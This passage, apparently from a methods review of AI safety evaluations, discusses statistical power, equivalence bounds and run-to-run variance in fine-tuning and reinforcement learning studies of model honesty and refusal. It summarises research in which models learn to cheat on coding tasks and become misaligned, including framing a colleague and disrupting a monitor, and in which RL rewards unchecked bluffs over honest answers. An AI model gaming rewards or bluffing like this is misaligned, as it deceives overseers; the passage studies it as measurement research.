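Kaplan's batteries differ widely in the smallest change they can detect. The table gives this minimum, in percentage points, for three comparisons that showed little or no change in self-interest.

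| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% dose against 0% | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% dose against 0% | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama, 0% dose against the original model | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

When Qwen reasons first, about 95% of its self-interest answers are aligned, which leaves little room for random variation. The share is about 85% for Qwen without reasoning and about 63% for Llama, so the same 30 questions give a much less precise result. Detecting a 5-point change in those noisier cases would take 50 to 140 questions. The harmful-request battery has 35 prompts, and the smallest change it can detect ranges from 11 to 23 points across all the comparisons Kaplan lists, so a model could lose a tenth of its refusals and the change would usually go undetected.

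Very low rates pose a different problem because the changes of interest are tiny. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Thousands of replies to the same eight questions would not meet this requirement, for the same reasons that apply to paraphrases.

### How large a change could be hiding

A non-significant result can mean that the model barely changed or that the test was too noisy to tell. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend equivalence testing to distinguish the two. The researcher first chooses a margin, such as five points, below which a change would be too small to matter. The researcher then tests whether the data rule out a fall of five points or more, and separately whether they rule out a rise of five points or more. If the data rule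 out both at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the true change lies within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval fits inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each side has its own 5% test.

Kaplan turns this into an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. In the example of 200 questions, the 90% interval for the fall from 92% to 88% runs from 0.4 to 7.6 points, so the equivalence bound is 7.6 points. Under the usual 5% test, "no significant change" correctly describes this result, but the model's honesty may have fallen by more than seven points.

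None of the following self-interest results from Kaplan's study is significant at the 5% level.

| Comparison | Estimated change | 90% interval | Equivalence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% dose against 0% | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | 2.9 |
| The same comparison, second seed | −2.3 | −4.3 to 0.0 | 4.3 |
| Llama, 0% dose against the original model | −2.2 | −8.6 to +4.2 | 8.6 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% dose against 0% | −4.7 | −9.2 to +0.3 | 9.2 |

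The second and third rows have almost the same estimate, but only the second row's interval rules out a change of five points. Even that conclusion is slightly uncertain, because the comparisons with reasoning on span different servers and the intervals don't include variation between servers.

The minimum detectable change depends only on the noise, not on the result, so it cannot substitute for an equivalence bound. Xu and colleagues conclude that any change in refusals was smaller than about eleven points, roughly the smallest change their 50-request probe could detect. But the 95% interval from their middle measurement extends to a fall of 19.6 points. A proper limit would require an interval that combines the three measurements.

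A change can also be both real and negligible, as Lakens (2017) points out in *Equivalence Tests*. In Kaplan's earlier study, a faster way of generating text, which in theory leaves the model's output unchanged, lowered Llama's quality rating by 0.14 points. The 95% interval excluded zero, but the loss was well within the 0.3-point margin Kaplan had set in advance.

Setting the margin in advance matters because a researcher who has seen the interval can always pick a margin that contains it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none had a margin set beforehand. Kaplan also acknowledges not having fixed the five-point margin for dispositions before the measurements. Where theory gives no guidance, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that researchers can reliably detect with the available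 resources. That seems a poor rule for safety tests, because it gives the smallest test the widest margin, even though the amount of extra harm that is tolerable doesn't depend on the evaluation budget.

The number of questions needed to establish equivalence also follows from Lakens. For a paired comparison with 80% power, when the true change is zero,

n = ((1.645 + 1.282) × s / margin)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences, roughly the square root of the share of answers that change. If 10% of answers change, a margin of five points requires about 340 independent questions, and a margin of 2.5 points requires about 1,370. Singh's tables of required sample sizes use 0.842 in place of 1.282, which allows for the estimate falling outside the margin on only one side. The tables therefore give about 60% power instead of the stated 80%, and their counts should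 be nearly 40% higher.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

The most important result in Kaplan's study is about a setting that many evaluations leave at its default. The table shows how many points the self-interest score changed relative to the 0% dose.

| Harmful share of the data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
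| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama, which has no reasoning phase | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

At a dose of 75%, the same weights scored about 1 point lower with reasoning on and 30 points lower with it off. The equivalence bound of 2.9 points was fair for the model with reasoning on, but it would have badly misled anyone who applied it to the weights themselves. The measurement with reasoning on was more precise, yet it missed the change. Nearly every answer was aligned, which kept the noise low but also left less room for models to differ. Kaplan thinks this ceiling explains only part of the gap, since it could hardly hide a 30-point drop.

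A few sentences of reasoning were enough to prevent most of the fall. In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, the fall was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points when the model could reason for up to 256 tokens.

The score can also depend on how the evaluation handles unfinished reasoning. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again. When Kaplan instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, a drop of about 4 points appeared at the 75% dose. If reinforcement learning makes a model reason for longer, a fixed token limit will cut off more replies at later checkpoints, and that alone may change the score.

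Reasoning can also make a model's conduct worse. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave harmful requests to four models from the older Qwen3 family. Turning reasoning on raised the rate of harmful answers in all four, from 7.6% to 23.1% in the 32-billion-parameter version. No general correction would therefore make a score with reasoning comparable to one without. Researchers have to use the same reasoning setting, token limit and treatment of unfinished answers at every checkpoint, and report them with the score. A model that can reason is worth testing with reasoning both on and off.

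### A first estimate that shrank

Kaplan chose the self-interest and oversight batteries after a preliminary run that covered seven dispositions with 47 questions. The overall score hardly moved in that run, but the self-interest score fell by about 18 points and the oversight score by about 16. Kaplan then wrote new questions for both. At the same dose and with reasoning turned on, self-interest fell 12 points on the new questions and oversight fell less than 3.

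The largest of several noisy estimates usually shrinks somewhat when researchers follow it up. It is usually the largest partly because the true change is large and partly because chance pushed it up, and chance is unlikely to push it up as much the second time. The preliminary interval for self-interest ran from about 7 to 30 points, so 12 points is consistent with it.

Selecting for statistical significance also inflates estimates. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, use the term "exaggeration ratio" for the factor by which a significant estimate overstates the true effect, and they warn that a significant estimate from a noisy study can also have the wrong sign. Suppose honesty truly fell by two points in the example of 200 questions. The test would find a significant change only about 15% of the time, and the estimated change would then be at least 4.3 points, more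 than double the true change. A researcher who notices a striking fall in one disposition out of many should therefore measure it again on new questions and report the second figure.

### How far the second seeds support the results

Kaplan also repeated three of the fine-tunes with a second seed. With reasoning on, Qwen fell by 1.2 and 2.3 points in the two runs at the 75% dose, and by 12.1 and 12.4 points at 100%. Llama fell by 30.6 and 25.3 points at 100%. The two runs in each pair agreed within their intervals.

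This is encouraging for the large effects, but it is weak evidence about small differences between runs. The smallest change the self-interest battery can detect on Llama is roughly 8 to 11 points, so two runs could differ by 5 points and still appear to agree. Measurements of the models' internal activations at one layer did reveal differences between runs. On some traits, two Qwen runs differed by about 20% of the full shift that harmful training produced, while changing the test prompts moved the readings by only 1 to 3%.

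Every other dose was tested with a single run. The sudden fall between 75% and 90% with reasoning on is more credible than a single run would be, because separate runs at 90, 95 and 99% all showed it. But the results come from two small models. Kaplan also pushed them hard in one direction with a fixed set of harmful answers, which probably makes runs more alike than in reinforcement learning, where the model generates new training answers in each run and the reward may not push honesty in any direction.

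## How much scores differ between repeated training runs

The scores for each of Kaplan's pairs of seeds agreed within their intervals, but three pairs of supervised runs can't show how much scores usually vary between runs. Five other studies repeated their training, or nearly did, and scored the results. Two of them used reinforcement learning, and only one of those scored ethical conduct. The spreads in all five include some evaluation noise, which a reader has to subtract before comparing the spreads.

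### Subtracting evaluation noise

When researchers train several runs of one recipe and test each of them, the scores differ partly because the models differ and partly because each measurement is noisy. The two sources are independent, so their variances add up:

observed variance between runs = run-to-run variance + variance from evaluation noise

Suppose five runs score 86, 88, 89, 91 and 93% on 200 questions. Their standard deviation is 2.7 points, so their variance is 7.3. The plain standard error of one score is about 2.2 points, which gives a variance of 4.7. Subtracting this from the variance between runs leaves 2.6, so the true dispositions of the runs have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the best estimate is zero, but the runs may still differ by less than the test can detect. The estimate is also rough because the 95% interval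 for a standard deviation estimated from five runs extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed value.

Correcting for noise with the plain standard error usually removes too much of the spread between runs, because that standard error includes variation in question difficulty that all the runs share, which doesn't spread their scores apart. The noise that does spread them apart comes from randomness in the answers and from each run having its own weak spots, since a short test may happen to hit more of one run's than another's. A claim about those 200 questions alone requires removing only the answer noise, but a claim about honesty in general requires removing both. Half the squared paired standard error between two runs estimates their combined variance.

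### Five seeds of supervised fine-tuning

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two instruction datasets with no safety-related questions. They ran each combination of model and dataset with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data (epochs). Together with some further runs on answers the Llama model had written itself, this gave 150 checkpoints. The harmfulness score is the share of 440 harmful requests that a model fulfils.

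Every checkpoint was tested at two temperatures to separate the effect of the training seed from that of sampling the answers. At temperature 0, almost all the variation between the five runs comes from training. At temperature 0.7, sampling adds to it. The widest reported gap between seeds was 0.73 versus 0.82, for the Llama model after four epochs on one of the datasets.

The range of five draws from a normal distribution averages 2.3 standard deviations, so a nine-point range suggests a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. Subtracting the plain standard error of 2.0 points in quadrature leaves 3.3, and the true figure for this setting is probably between 3.3 and 3.9. But this range is the widest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch at that temperature. Even if seeds made no difference, two points of noise would produce a nine-point range in about 1% of settings, so finding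 one among 20 is less surprising than finding one in a single setting.

Some of the study's conclusions depend much more on the seed than others do. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every combination, and a single run would have been enough to detect this. The Llama models were also slightly more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with one run could have concluded the opposite.

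Fraser and colleagues also tested one fine-tuned model five times and found that its scores generally varied more than the original model's. A null test on the starting model may therefore understate the noise at later checkpoints.

### How often a model fails

Chang and colleagues ran the largest study of repeated training, using supervised and preference training but no reinforcement learning. They started with 75 base models from an existing collection, which covered 25 data recipes with three pretraining seeds each. A data recipe here means only the pretraining text and how it was filtered and mixed, not everything fixed by design. They gave every base model the same safety training with two seeds, producing 150 models, and sampled 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

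A model's overall failure rate is the share of these answers that are not refusals. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in this rate between models, the pretraining run for 32%, and the seed of the later training for 19%. These shares are rough, with intervals of 12 to 70% for the data recipe and 16 to 59% for the pretraining run.

One model's failure rate typically differed from the long-run average for its data recipe by 3.44 percentage points. The recipes' averages varied about as much, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Comparing two recipes using one model from each would have put them in the wrong order 23% of the time. With three base models per recipe, the standard error of a recipe's estimated average falls to 1.99 points.

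If the 32% and 19% shares also hold on this scale, the pretraining run contributes a standard deviation of about 2.7 points and the later seed about 2.1. Researchers who study reinforcement learning usually start all their runs from one model, so the spread between seeds can't show how a model from another pretraining run would have responded to the same recipe.

The judge often misclassified refusals as compliance, so the absolute rates call for some caution. The average failure rate was 52.8% according to the judge and 27.8% after a correction based on human labels. The 3.44 points are based on the judge's uncorrected scores.

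### Which prompts a model fails on

Chang and colleagues correlated the failure rates of two models prompt by prompt, to measure their pattern of failures separately from their overall rates. Two models can each refuse 90% of the prompts but fail on entirely different ones. The pattern can also be the same when the overall rates differ, as when one model fails twice as often as the other on every prompt.

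The design resembles a human twin study, which compares pairs of twins who share different amounts of their genes. Two models built on the same base model correspond to identical twins.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run (only the later seed differs) | 0.984 |
| Data recipe, but not the pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and a new data recipe lowers it by only another 0.032. All 25 data recipes showed the same ordering. Where a model failed therefore depended mostly on the particular pretraining run and very little on the data, though the data considerably affected how often it failed.

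These correlations are corrected for answer noise. With only 20 answers per prompt, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. The correction divides the raw correlation by the models' reliability, which is the correlation each would have with itself on fresh answers. Twins in one group of models had a raw correlation of 0.930 and a reliability of about 0.945, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.984.

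The pattern was distinctive enough that, given one twin's failure rates on 50 randomly chosen prompts, Chang and colleagues could pick out the other from models of all 75 pretraining runs 98% of the time. But even between twins, failure rates on individual prompts were less consistent than the correlation implies. When one model failed a prompt at least 90% of the time, its twin failed it that often in only 75% of cases, and a model from another pretraining run on the same data did so in 61%.

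For a disposition score, the overall rate is what counts. The pattern matters when a researcher says where the change happened, for example that training weakened refusals about fraud but not about weapons. Such a claim can be true of one run but not of another pretraining run with the same average. The pattern also affects precision, since pairing should help less when two models come from different pretraining runs.

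### Short tests make runs look more different

Every run has its own weak spots, so two runs with equal overall rates can still get quite different scores on a short test. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) show in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* how quickly such gaps can shrink as the test gets longer. They used supervised training to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice under several learning schedules (plans for how large the weight updates are at each stage). A judge then rated its answers to other questions from 0 to 100 for harmlessness.

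They wanted to know whether any run had learned the financial data at least as well as another while staying more harmless. They looked for pairs in which the run with the lower training loss, meaning the closer fit to the data, also had the better harmlessness score, and recorded the largest gap.

| Number of questions | Harmful requests: largest gap | Ordinary user questions: largest gap |
|---|---|---|
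| 24 | 15.7 | 18.8 |
| 50 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 8.7 |
| 200 | – | 4.1 |
| 320 | 2.1 | – |

The model answered each question 50 or 100 times, so random variation in its answers added little noise even with 24 questions. Most of the 15.7 points must have come from which questions were in the test. If the runs had truly differed by many points in overall harmlessness, the gap would have levelled off at that difference instead of continuing to shrink.

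These figures measure run-to-run variance only indirectly, because the runs differed in their learning schedules as well as by chance. The measure also ignores every pair in which the better-fitted run was more harmful, the result the researchers expected. Ignoring those pairs may also explain why the gap on harmful requests fell faster than the square root of the number of questions would predict. On the longer test, the scores followed the training loss more closely, so there were fewer unexpected pairs to count.

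The result still matters for interpreting other studies. A team that tests two seeds on 24 questions and finds a 15-point gap may have learned very little about the seeds, even if it sampled a hundred answers per question.

### Repeating a run with the same seed

Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed, with identical starting weights and data order. After safety training, the failure patterns of models from these same-seed runs had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.985 for twins from the same data recipe and 0.814 for models from different pretraining seeds. Numerical differences in the hardware and software removed most of the resemblance between twins. Sharing only the starting weights, or only the data order, had no detectable effect.

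The later preference stage of training was far more repeatable. In a separate check, Chang and colleagues started from one supervised-trained model and ran the preference stage four times, twice with the same seed and once each with two other seeds. The table shows the percentage of prompts each resulting model refused on four of the seven test sets.

| Test set | Seed A | Seed A again | Seed B | Seed C |
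|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench, harmless requests that look harmful | 37.3 | 36.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| WildJailbreak | 52.9 | 52.8 | 46.6 | 48.1 |
| SORRY-Bench | 71.6 | 71.1 | 67.4 | 70.1 |
| StrongREJECT | 91.2 | 90.9 | 88.3 | 89.9 |

Across all seven sets, repeating the run with the same seed changed the refusal rate by at most 1.6 points, but a new seed, which changed only the order of the examples, moved it by up to 7.6 points. Random variation in the sampled answers can't explain that difference, because its standard error on OR-Bench is roughly 0.3 points with 20 answers to each of about a thousand prompts.

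The models trained with seeds B and C refused less than the seed A model on all seven sets. With only seeds A and B, a researcher could conclude that those two models differ, but the seven results would not be independent confirmations of a broader finding. If chance variation in a training run changes a model's general willingness to refuse, its scores on every refusal test will shift together.

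It isn't obvious which of these cases reinforcement learning resembles. It is usually much shorter than pretraining, so numerical differences have less time to accumulate. But the model's answers affect how its weights are updated, which in turn changes its later answers, and this feedback can amplify the differences.

### Two seeds of reinforcement learning

The most direct evidence on ethical conduct comes from *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, UK AI Security Institute, March 2026). Anthropic had reported that models that learn to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also become misaligned on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this result with open models. They trained each model on synthetic documents that described the cheats, then ran reinforcement learning with two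 seeds per model.

Whether a model learned to cheat did not vary between seeds. Both runs of each of the two Olmo models learned to cheat, and neither run of either GPT-OSS model did. How badly the models then behaved varied much more. The table shows misalignment rates for Olmo 7B, both aggregated over several tests and on Frame Colleague, the scenario where the rate changed most. In the second setting, which the team ran by mistake, the training prompt also described the cheats.

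| Setting | Measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Aggregate | 12.8% | 10.0% |
| Documents only | Frame Colleague | 65% | 39% |
| Documents and prompt | Aggregate | 10.1% | 14.8% |
| Documents and prompt | Frame Colleague | 44% | 71% |

With seed 1, adding the prompt lowers Frame Colleague from 65% to 44%, so a researcher who ran only that seed would conclude that the prompt makes the model better behaved. With seed 2, adding the prompt raises it from 39% to 71%. The reversal also means that neither seed is inherently bad. The same random numbers lead to different answers and updates under a different prompt.

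Evaluation noise is unlikely to account for these gaps. The Frame Colleague rates are all whole percentages, which is consistent with 100 answers per model. If so, the gaps of 26 and 27 points are each about four standard errors. The standard deviation between runs is about 18 points, estimated from the two pairs after subtracting answer noise. With only two pairs, that estimate is very uncertain, and its 95% interval starts at roughly 10 points and has no useful upper limit.

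The aggregate score hides some of the difference between seeds. In the documents-only setting, seed 1 was worse on Frame Colleague but seed 2 was worse on the other three tests, so the differences partly cancelled. The same happened with Olmo 32B. Its two runs had aggregates of 6.3% and 5.7%, but their rates were 25% and 15% on Frame Colleague, and 9% and 15% on a test of disrupting a monitor. With 100 answers per rate, neither gap is significant, so these results don't show whether the 32B runs differ more than their aggregates do.

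The aggregates also seem to use the wrong divisor. They equal the sum of the four published rates divided by six, as if two tests the team dropped still counted as zeros. Dividing by four gives 19.3% and 15.0% in the documents-only setting and 15.2% and 22.2% in the other, which makes the gaps between seeds 50% larger.

For every run but one, Golechha and colleagues picked a checkpoint by hand, just after the model had reached its peak rate of cheating. Runs can reach that point at different steps, so a gap between seeds may partly reflect the choice of checkpoint. Using the same step in every run would have removed the need for judgement, but it would have compared models at different stages of learning to cheat.

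The control, which used the same reinforcement learning with the cheats disabled, also drifted slightly towards misalignment in Olmo 7B. This makes it less clear that the increase in seed 1 came from learning to cheat, even though that run had the highest aggregate score in the documents-only setting. Controls also vary between runs, so a comparison that repeats the treated runs but not the control still depends on a single control run.

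### Reinforcement learning runs that agree on ability

*Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang et al., 2026) compares three nearly identical reinforcement learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter model that carries out programming tasks. The runs used the same starting checkpoint, tasks and method, but differed in the step at which the team saved the model and, in one case, in the learning rate. All the scores measure ability, not honesty or harm-avoidance.

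| Test | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | 35.7 | 35.7 | 31.3 |
| OpenThoughts-TBLite | 16.0 | 19.3 | 15.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 13.5 | 8.6 | 12.4 |
| Average | 21.7 | 21.2 | 19.7 |

The averages span two points, and Raoof and colleagues conclude that their training is reproducible to about that level. Scores on individual benchmarks span four or five points, so the two-point figure does not apply to any one of them.

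Most of the spread in the averages is evaluation noise. Each model attempted every task three times, and the standard errors from those attempts are between 1.2 and 1.8 points per test, or about 0.9 for an average of three tests. The standard deviation of the averages is 1.1 points. Removing this noise leaves a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero with three runs. The team also evaluated one checkpoint twice, and the two evaluations differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and by about 11 on one with only 50 tasks.

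The agreement covers only part of the training. In the headline run, the average reward collapsed from about 0.5 to 0.14 after the team had saved its model. The three runs therefore show that the earlier phase is repeatable, but not whether another run would collapse at the same point.

Runs may well agree less on honesty than on these benchmarks, because training here rewarded passing software tests, and the benchmarks measure much the same skill. Runs can also disagree on benchmarks unrelated to ethics. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, changing the seed changed the score on a Greek benchmark by 7.7 points.

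### The measurements on one scale

Ranges, standard errors and gaps between pairs are hard to compare directly, so the table converts them into approximate standard deviations between runs, in percentage points. These are adjusted for evaluation noise where the published figures make that possible. The table excludes the runs by Zhang and colleagues because their learning schedules differed by design.

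| Study | Training | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser and colleagues | Supervised | Harmful requests fulfilled, widest setting | 3.3 to 3.9 |
| Chang and colleagues | Pretraining, then supervised and preference training | Jailbreak prompts not refused | 3.4 |
| Chang and colleagues | Preference stage only | Refusals on seven test sets | 1.5 to 4.1 |
| Golechha and colleagues, Olmo 7B | Reinforcement learning | Misalignment, published aggregate | 2.6 |
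| Golechha and colleagues, Olmo 7B | Reinforcement learning | Misalignment, Frame Colleague | 18 |
| Raoof and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Ability, average of three tests | 0.5 |

The estimates for ethical conduct averaged over many prompts or several tests mostly lie between 2 and 4 points. Scores on a single scenario can vary far more, because there are no other scenarios to average out a run's weakness on it. The reinforcement learning figures are the least certain in the table because they come from two pairs of runs and one set of three.

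A standard deviation of 3 points is large compared with the changes that researchers often report. If runs of the same training recipe vary by that much, the true scores of two runs will differ by four points or more about a third of the time, however many questions the test contains.

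## Why identical reinforcement learning recipes can end in different places

A standard deviation suits runs that scatter around a typical score, but repeated reinforcement learning runs don't always do that. A model may keep its honesty in one run and lose most of it in another run of the same recipe, or all the runs may change in the same way but dozens of steps apart. Bottman and Oblomkov documented one case unusually well, because they worked out from the reward where runs should become unpredictable and then trained several seeds there.

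### A reward for a claim that nobody checks

Most of their repeated runs use logic puzzles instead of the Python functions described earlier. In each puzzle, a model with 3 billion parameters gets some facts, some if-then rules and a goal, and must decide whether the goal follows. A "derivable" answer should include a proof. An "underivable" answer must include a list of everything that does follow, which a program checks. The reward is 1 for a valid proof, b for "derivable" without a valid proof, r for "underivable" with a correct list, and 0 for "underivable" with a faulty list.

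Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately reward unproved claims in these puzzles, though they could easily have given them no reward. They do this so that "derivable" has the same role as "correct" in the Python task, where tests can't confirm the claim. When the goal doesn't follow, "derivable" is a bluff that always earns a reward of b. An honest attempt earns r only if its list is right, which happens with probability p. Before reinforcement learning, p was 77% for the model they trained on puzzles with two-level proofs and 66% for the one trained on three-level proofs.

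The honesty test uses 400 held-out puzzles whose goals are underivable. The score is the percentage of these puzzles for which the model's most probable answer is "underivable". Its standard error is at most 2.5 points, so evaluation noise can't explain swings of 30 or 40 points.

### Where bluffing starts to pay

GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. Take a group of n answers to a puzzle whose goal doesn't follow, and suppose k of them are bluffs and the rest are attempts. The expected average reward of the group is

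average = (k × b + (n − k) × p × r) / n

Subtracting this from the expected reward of each kind of answer gives

expected advantage of a bluff = (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

expected advantage of an attempt = k/n × (pr − b)

The mix of answers in a group affects the size of the average update but not its direction. Whenever a group contains both attempts and bluffs, the average update favours attempts if pr is greater than b and bluffs if pr is less than b. The simplest prediction is therefore that honesty survives when pr/b is above 1 and collapses when it is below 1.

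Close to the threshold, luck can easily outweigh this average push. With b = 0.6, r = 0.737 and p = 77%, the ratio is 0.95, and an attempt earns on average only 0.03 less than a bluff. But each attempt earns either 0.737 or nothing. In a group of two bluffs and six attempts, the average attempt earns more than a bluff about 59% of the time. Attempts still earn less on average because their shortfall in the other groups is larger than their lead in these.

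The derivation uses the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that dividing by it would lower the threshold ratio for the two-level model from about 1 to 0.77. They did not train with the division, so this is untested. If they are right, two teams with the same payoffs could get opposite results because their software has different defaults.

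### The pull from puzzles where the claim is true

The simple comparison ignores half of the training data. On puzzles whose goal does follow, "derivable" is the right answer, and an update that makes it more probable there also makes it more probable where it is a bluff. Including this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov show that a training step makes the model more honest on average only if

p̃ × r / b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_o × c) / (W_t × b)

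The proof assumes small steps and replaces each puzzle's influence on every other puzzle with an average. The two W terms measure how undecided the model is. If h is the probability that the model answers "underivable" to a puzzle, that puzzle adds h(1 − h) to the total, which is 1/4 when the model gives that answer half the time and 0 when it always or never does.

| Term | Meaning | During training |
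|---|---|---|
| p̃ | Success rate of attempts, weighted towards puzzles that still get both answers | Rises when a checker pays only for correct lists |
| W_t | Indecision on puzzles where "derivable" is a bluff | Small whenever the answers are nearly unanimous, whether honest or not |
| W_o | Indecision on puzzles where "derivable" is right | Falls close to zero within about 13 to 18 steps |
| c | How much more the right answer earns than the wrong one on those other puzzles | Stays near 1 |
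| s | How strongly an update on one kind of puzzle moves the answers to the other kind | Measured once, before training, and treated as constant |

For the two-level model, s was 1.03 and W_o was 1.57 times W_t at the start. With c near 1 and b at 0.6, the right-hand side starts at about 3.7, so training initially pushes towards bluffing at every ratio tested. The model soon learns to say "derivable" where it is true, which shrinks W_o and brings the right-hand side down to about 1. From then on the simple comparison applies, with p now being the model's current success rate instead of its original one.

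That exception lets a run escape from below the threshold. At a starting ratio of 0.95, attempts earn more on average than bluffs once their success rate passes b/r, or 81%. At 0.93 the rate has to pass 83%, and at 0.80 it has to pass 97%. Training with a checker raised the success rate from 77% to about 86 or 87%, so the first two rates were reachable but the third was not. But the model improves at attempts only by making them, and bluffs are replacing them in the meantime. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. A run that keeps making attempts a little longer gets more practice, which makes its later attempts more likely to succeed.

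### What the seeds did near the threshold

At a ratio of 0.95, four seeds of the two-level model gave these honesty scores, in percent. The seed changed the order of the training data.

| Step | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 88 | 47 | 30 | 43 | 82 | 80 | 82 | 85 |
| Seed 2 | 89 | 61 | 42 | 6 | 38 | 81 | 75 | 68 |
| Seed 3 | 90 | 54 | 48 | 71 | 62 | 86 | 89 | 78 |
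| Seed 4 | 88 | 58 | 39 | 72 | 69 | 51 | 42 | 83 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 6 | 8 | 31 | 18 | 16 | 21 | 8 |

Scores in all four runs fell and then rose again, ending between 68% and 85%. The standard deviation between runs was 1 point at step 20, 31 points at step 80 and 8 points at the end. Because run-to-run variance depends on the training step, a researcher who tested only the checkpoints from step 20 would think this recipe almost perfectly repeatable, and one who tested only those from step 80 would think it very erratic.

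Bottman and Oblomkov trained four more runs under a reward they call a lottery. It gives a reward of r for the answer "underivable" a random 77% of the time, whether or not the list is correct. The expected reward starts out the same, but getting better at the lists does not increase it. All four runs collapsed to 1% or less, so the recovery depended on the reward for correct lists.

At 0.93, two runs with different seeds were trained with the checker for 100 steps. One ended at 76% honesty. The other fell to 7% at step 80 and was back at 35% when training stopped. The two had been equally honest through step 30, but at step 40 the run that ended at 76% was behind, at 40% against 67%, so choosing by scores at that point would have picked the run that ended lower.

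The runs at 0.92 used the three-level model and lasted 160 steps. None of the three checked seeds survived, which required ending with at least 60% honest answers. Their scores had fallen to between 4% and 15% by step 40, then rose to 20%, 36% and 47% by the end, while three lottery runs ended at practically zero. Only one of the checked runs counts as collapsed, and its final score of 19.5% was so close to the 20% cut-off that three more honest answers out of 400 would have changed its label.

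Some of the apparent difference in outcome between identical runs may be a difference in timing, which weakens the evidence for a permanent split. The losing run at 0.93 scored 7% at step 80 and 35% at step 100. Seed 2 at 0.95 scored 6% and 38% at the same steps, then jumped to 81% by step 120. With 60 more steps, the losing run might have recovered too. The labels at 0.95 also depend on the length of training, since only three of the four seeds were above 60% at steps 100, 120 and 140.

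Runs far from the threshold agree much better. Two seeds at 0.80 both collapsed. A rerun of the first seed on a different computing cluster scored 89% at step 20, where the original had scored 85%, and then also collapsed. Numerical differences between machines matter little when the reward pushes hard in one direction. Nobody reran a run at 0.93, so it is unknown whether these differences could change the outcome there.

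### Predicting the odds

Bottman and Oblomkov also simulated the race, applying the full condition step by step and assuming that the checker raises the success rate in proportion to the number of attempts, up to a ceiling. The only randomness in the simulation is which puzzles and answers come up. They fitted its constants to runs well away from the ratios in question and used two versions of the weight update, which fitted those runs equally well.

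In simulations of the two-level model, the chance of surviving was zero at a ratio of 0.80, while survival was practically certain after 160 steps at 0.95. At 0.93, after 100 steps, the chance was 15% in one version and 59% in the other. If the simulation is roughly right, a team that trains a single run at 0.93 learns very little about the recipe, because the outcome depends largely on chance. Real runs probably vary more than simulated ones, because the simulation leaves out hardware and other sources of randomness.

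They recorded the forecasts for the three-level model before the runs at 0.92 had finished. The forecasts were that each checked seed had a 4 to 13% chance of surviving and that every lottery seed would collapse. Both held, but the first was not very demanding. At those odds, there was a 66 to 88% chance that none of the three checked runs would survive, so a considerably less accurate simulation could also have passed. A riskier forecast was that the checked runs would stay more honest than the lottery runs even while losing, and from step 60 on, all of them did. The simulation was less accurate on the details. By step 40, all three checked runs had fallen below one version's range for 80% of runs, and two had fallen below the other version's range.

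Another experiment supports the idea that the early stages of a run decide how it ends. Bottman and Oblomkov first trained the three-level model for 200 steps while rewarding only valid proofs and correct lists, which raised its success rate from 66% to 77%. They then switched to the payoffs at 0.92, under which all three earlier seeds had ended with low honesty. Three runs from the improved model ended between 78% and 82% honest. The same payoffs can evidently sustain either high or low honesty, depending on the model's state when they take effect.

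### A dip that looks like a collapse

Just above the threshold, the pull from the other puzzles makes honesty fall before it rises. The dip is modest on the puzzles. At ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, the two-level model's honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94% and later climbed to between 94% and 98%.

On the Python task, the dip goes almost to zero. These are the percentages of buggy functions that a 3-billion-parameter coding model called buggy in two runs, one on each side of the threshold.

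| Step | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio 0.95 | 66 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
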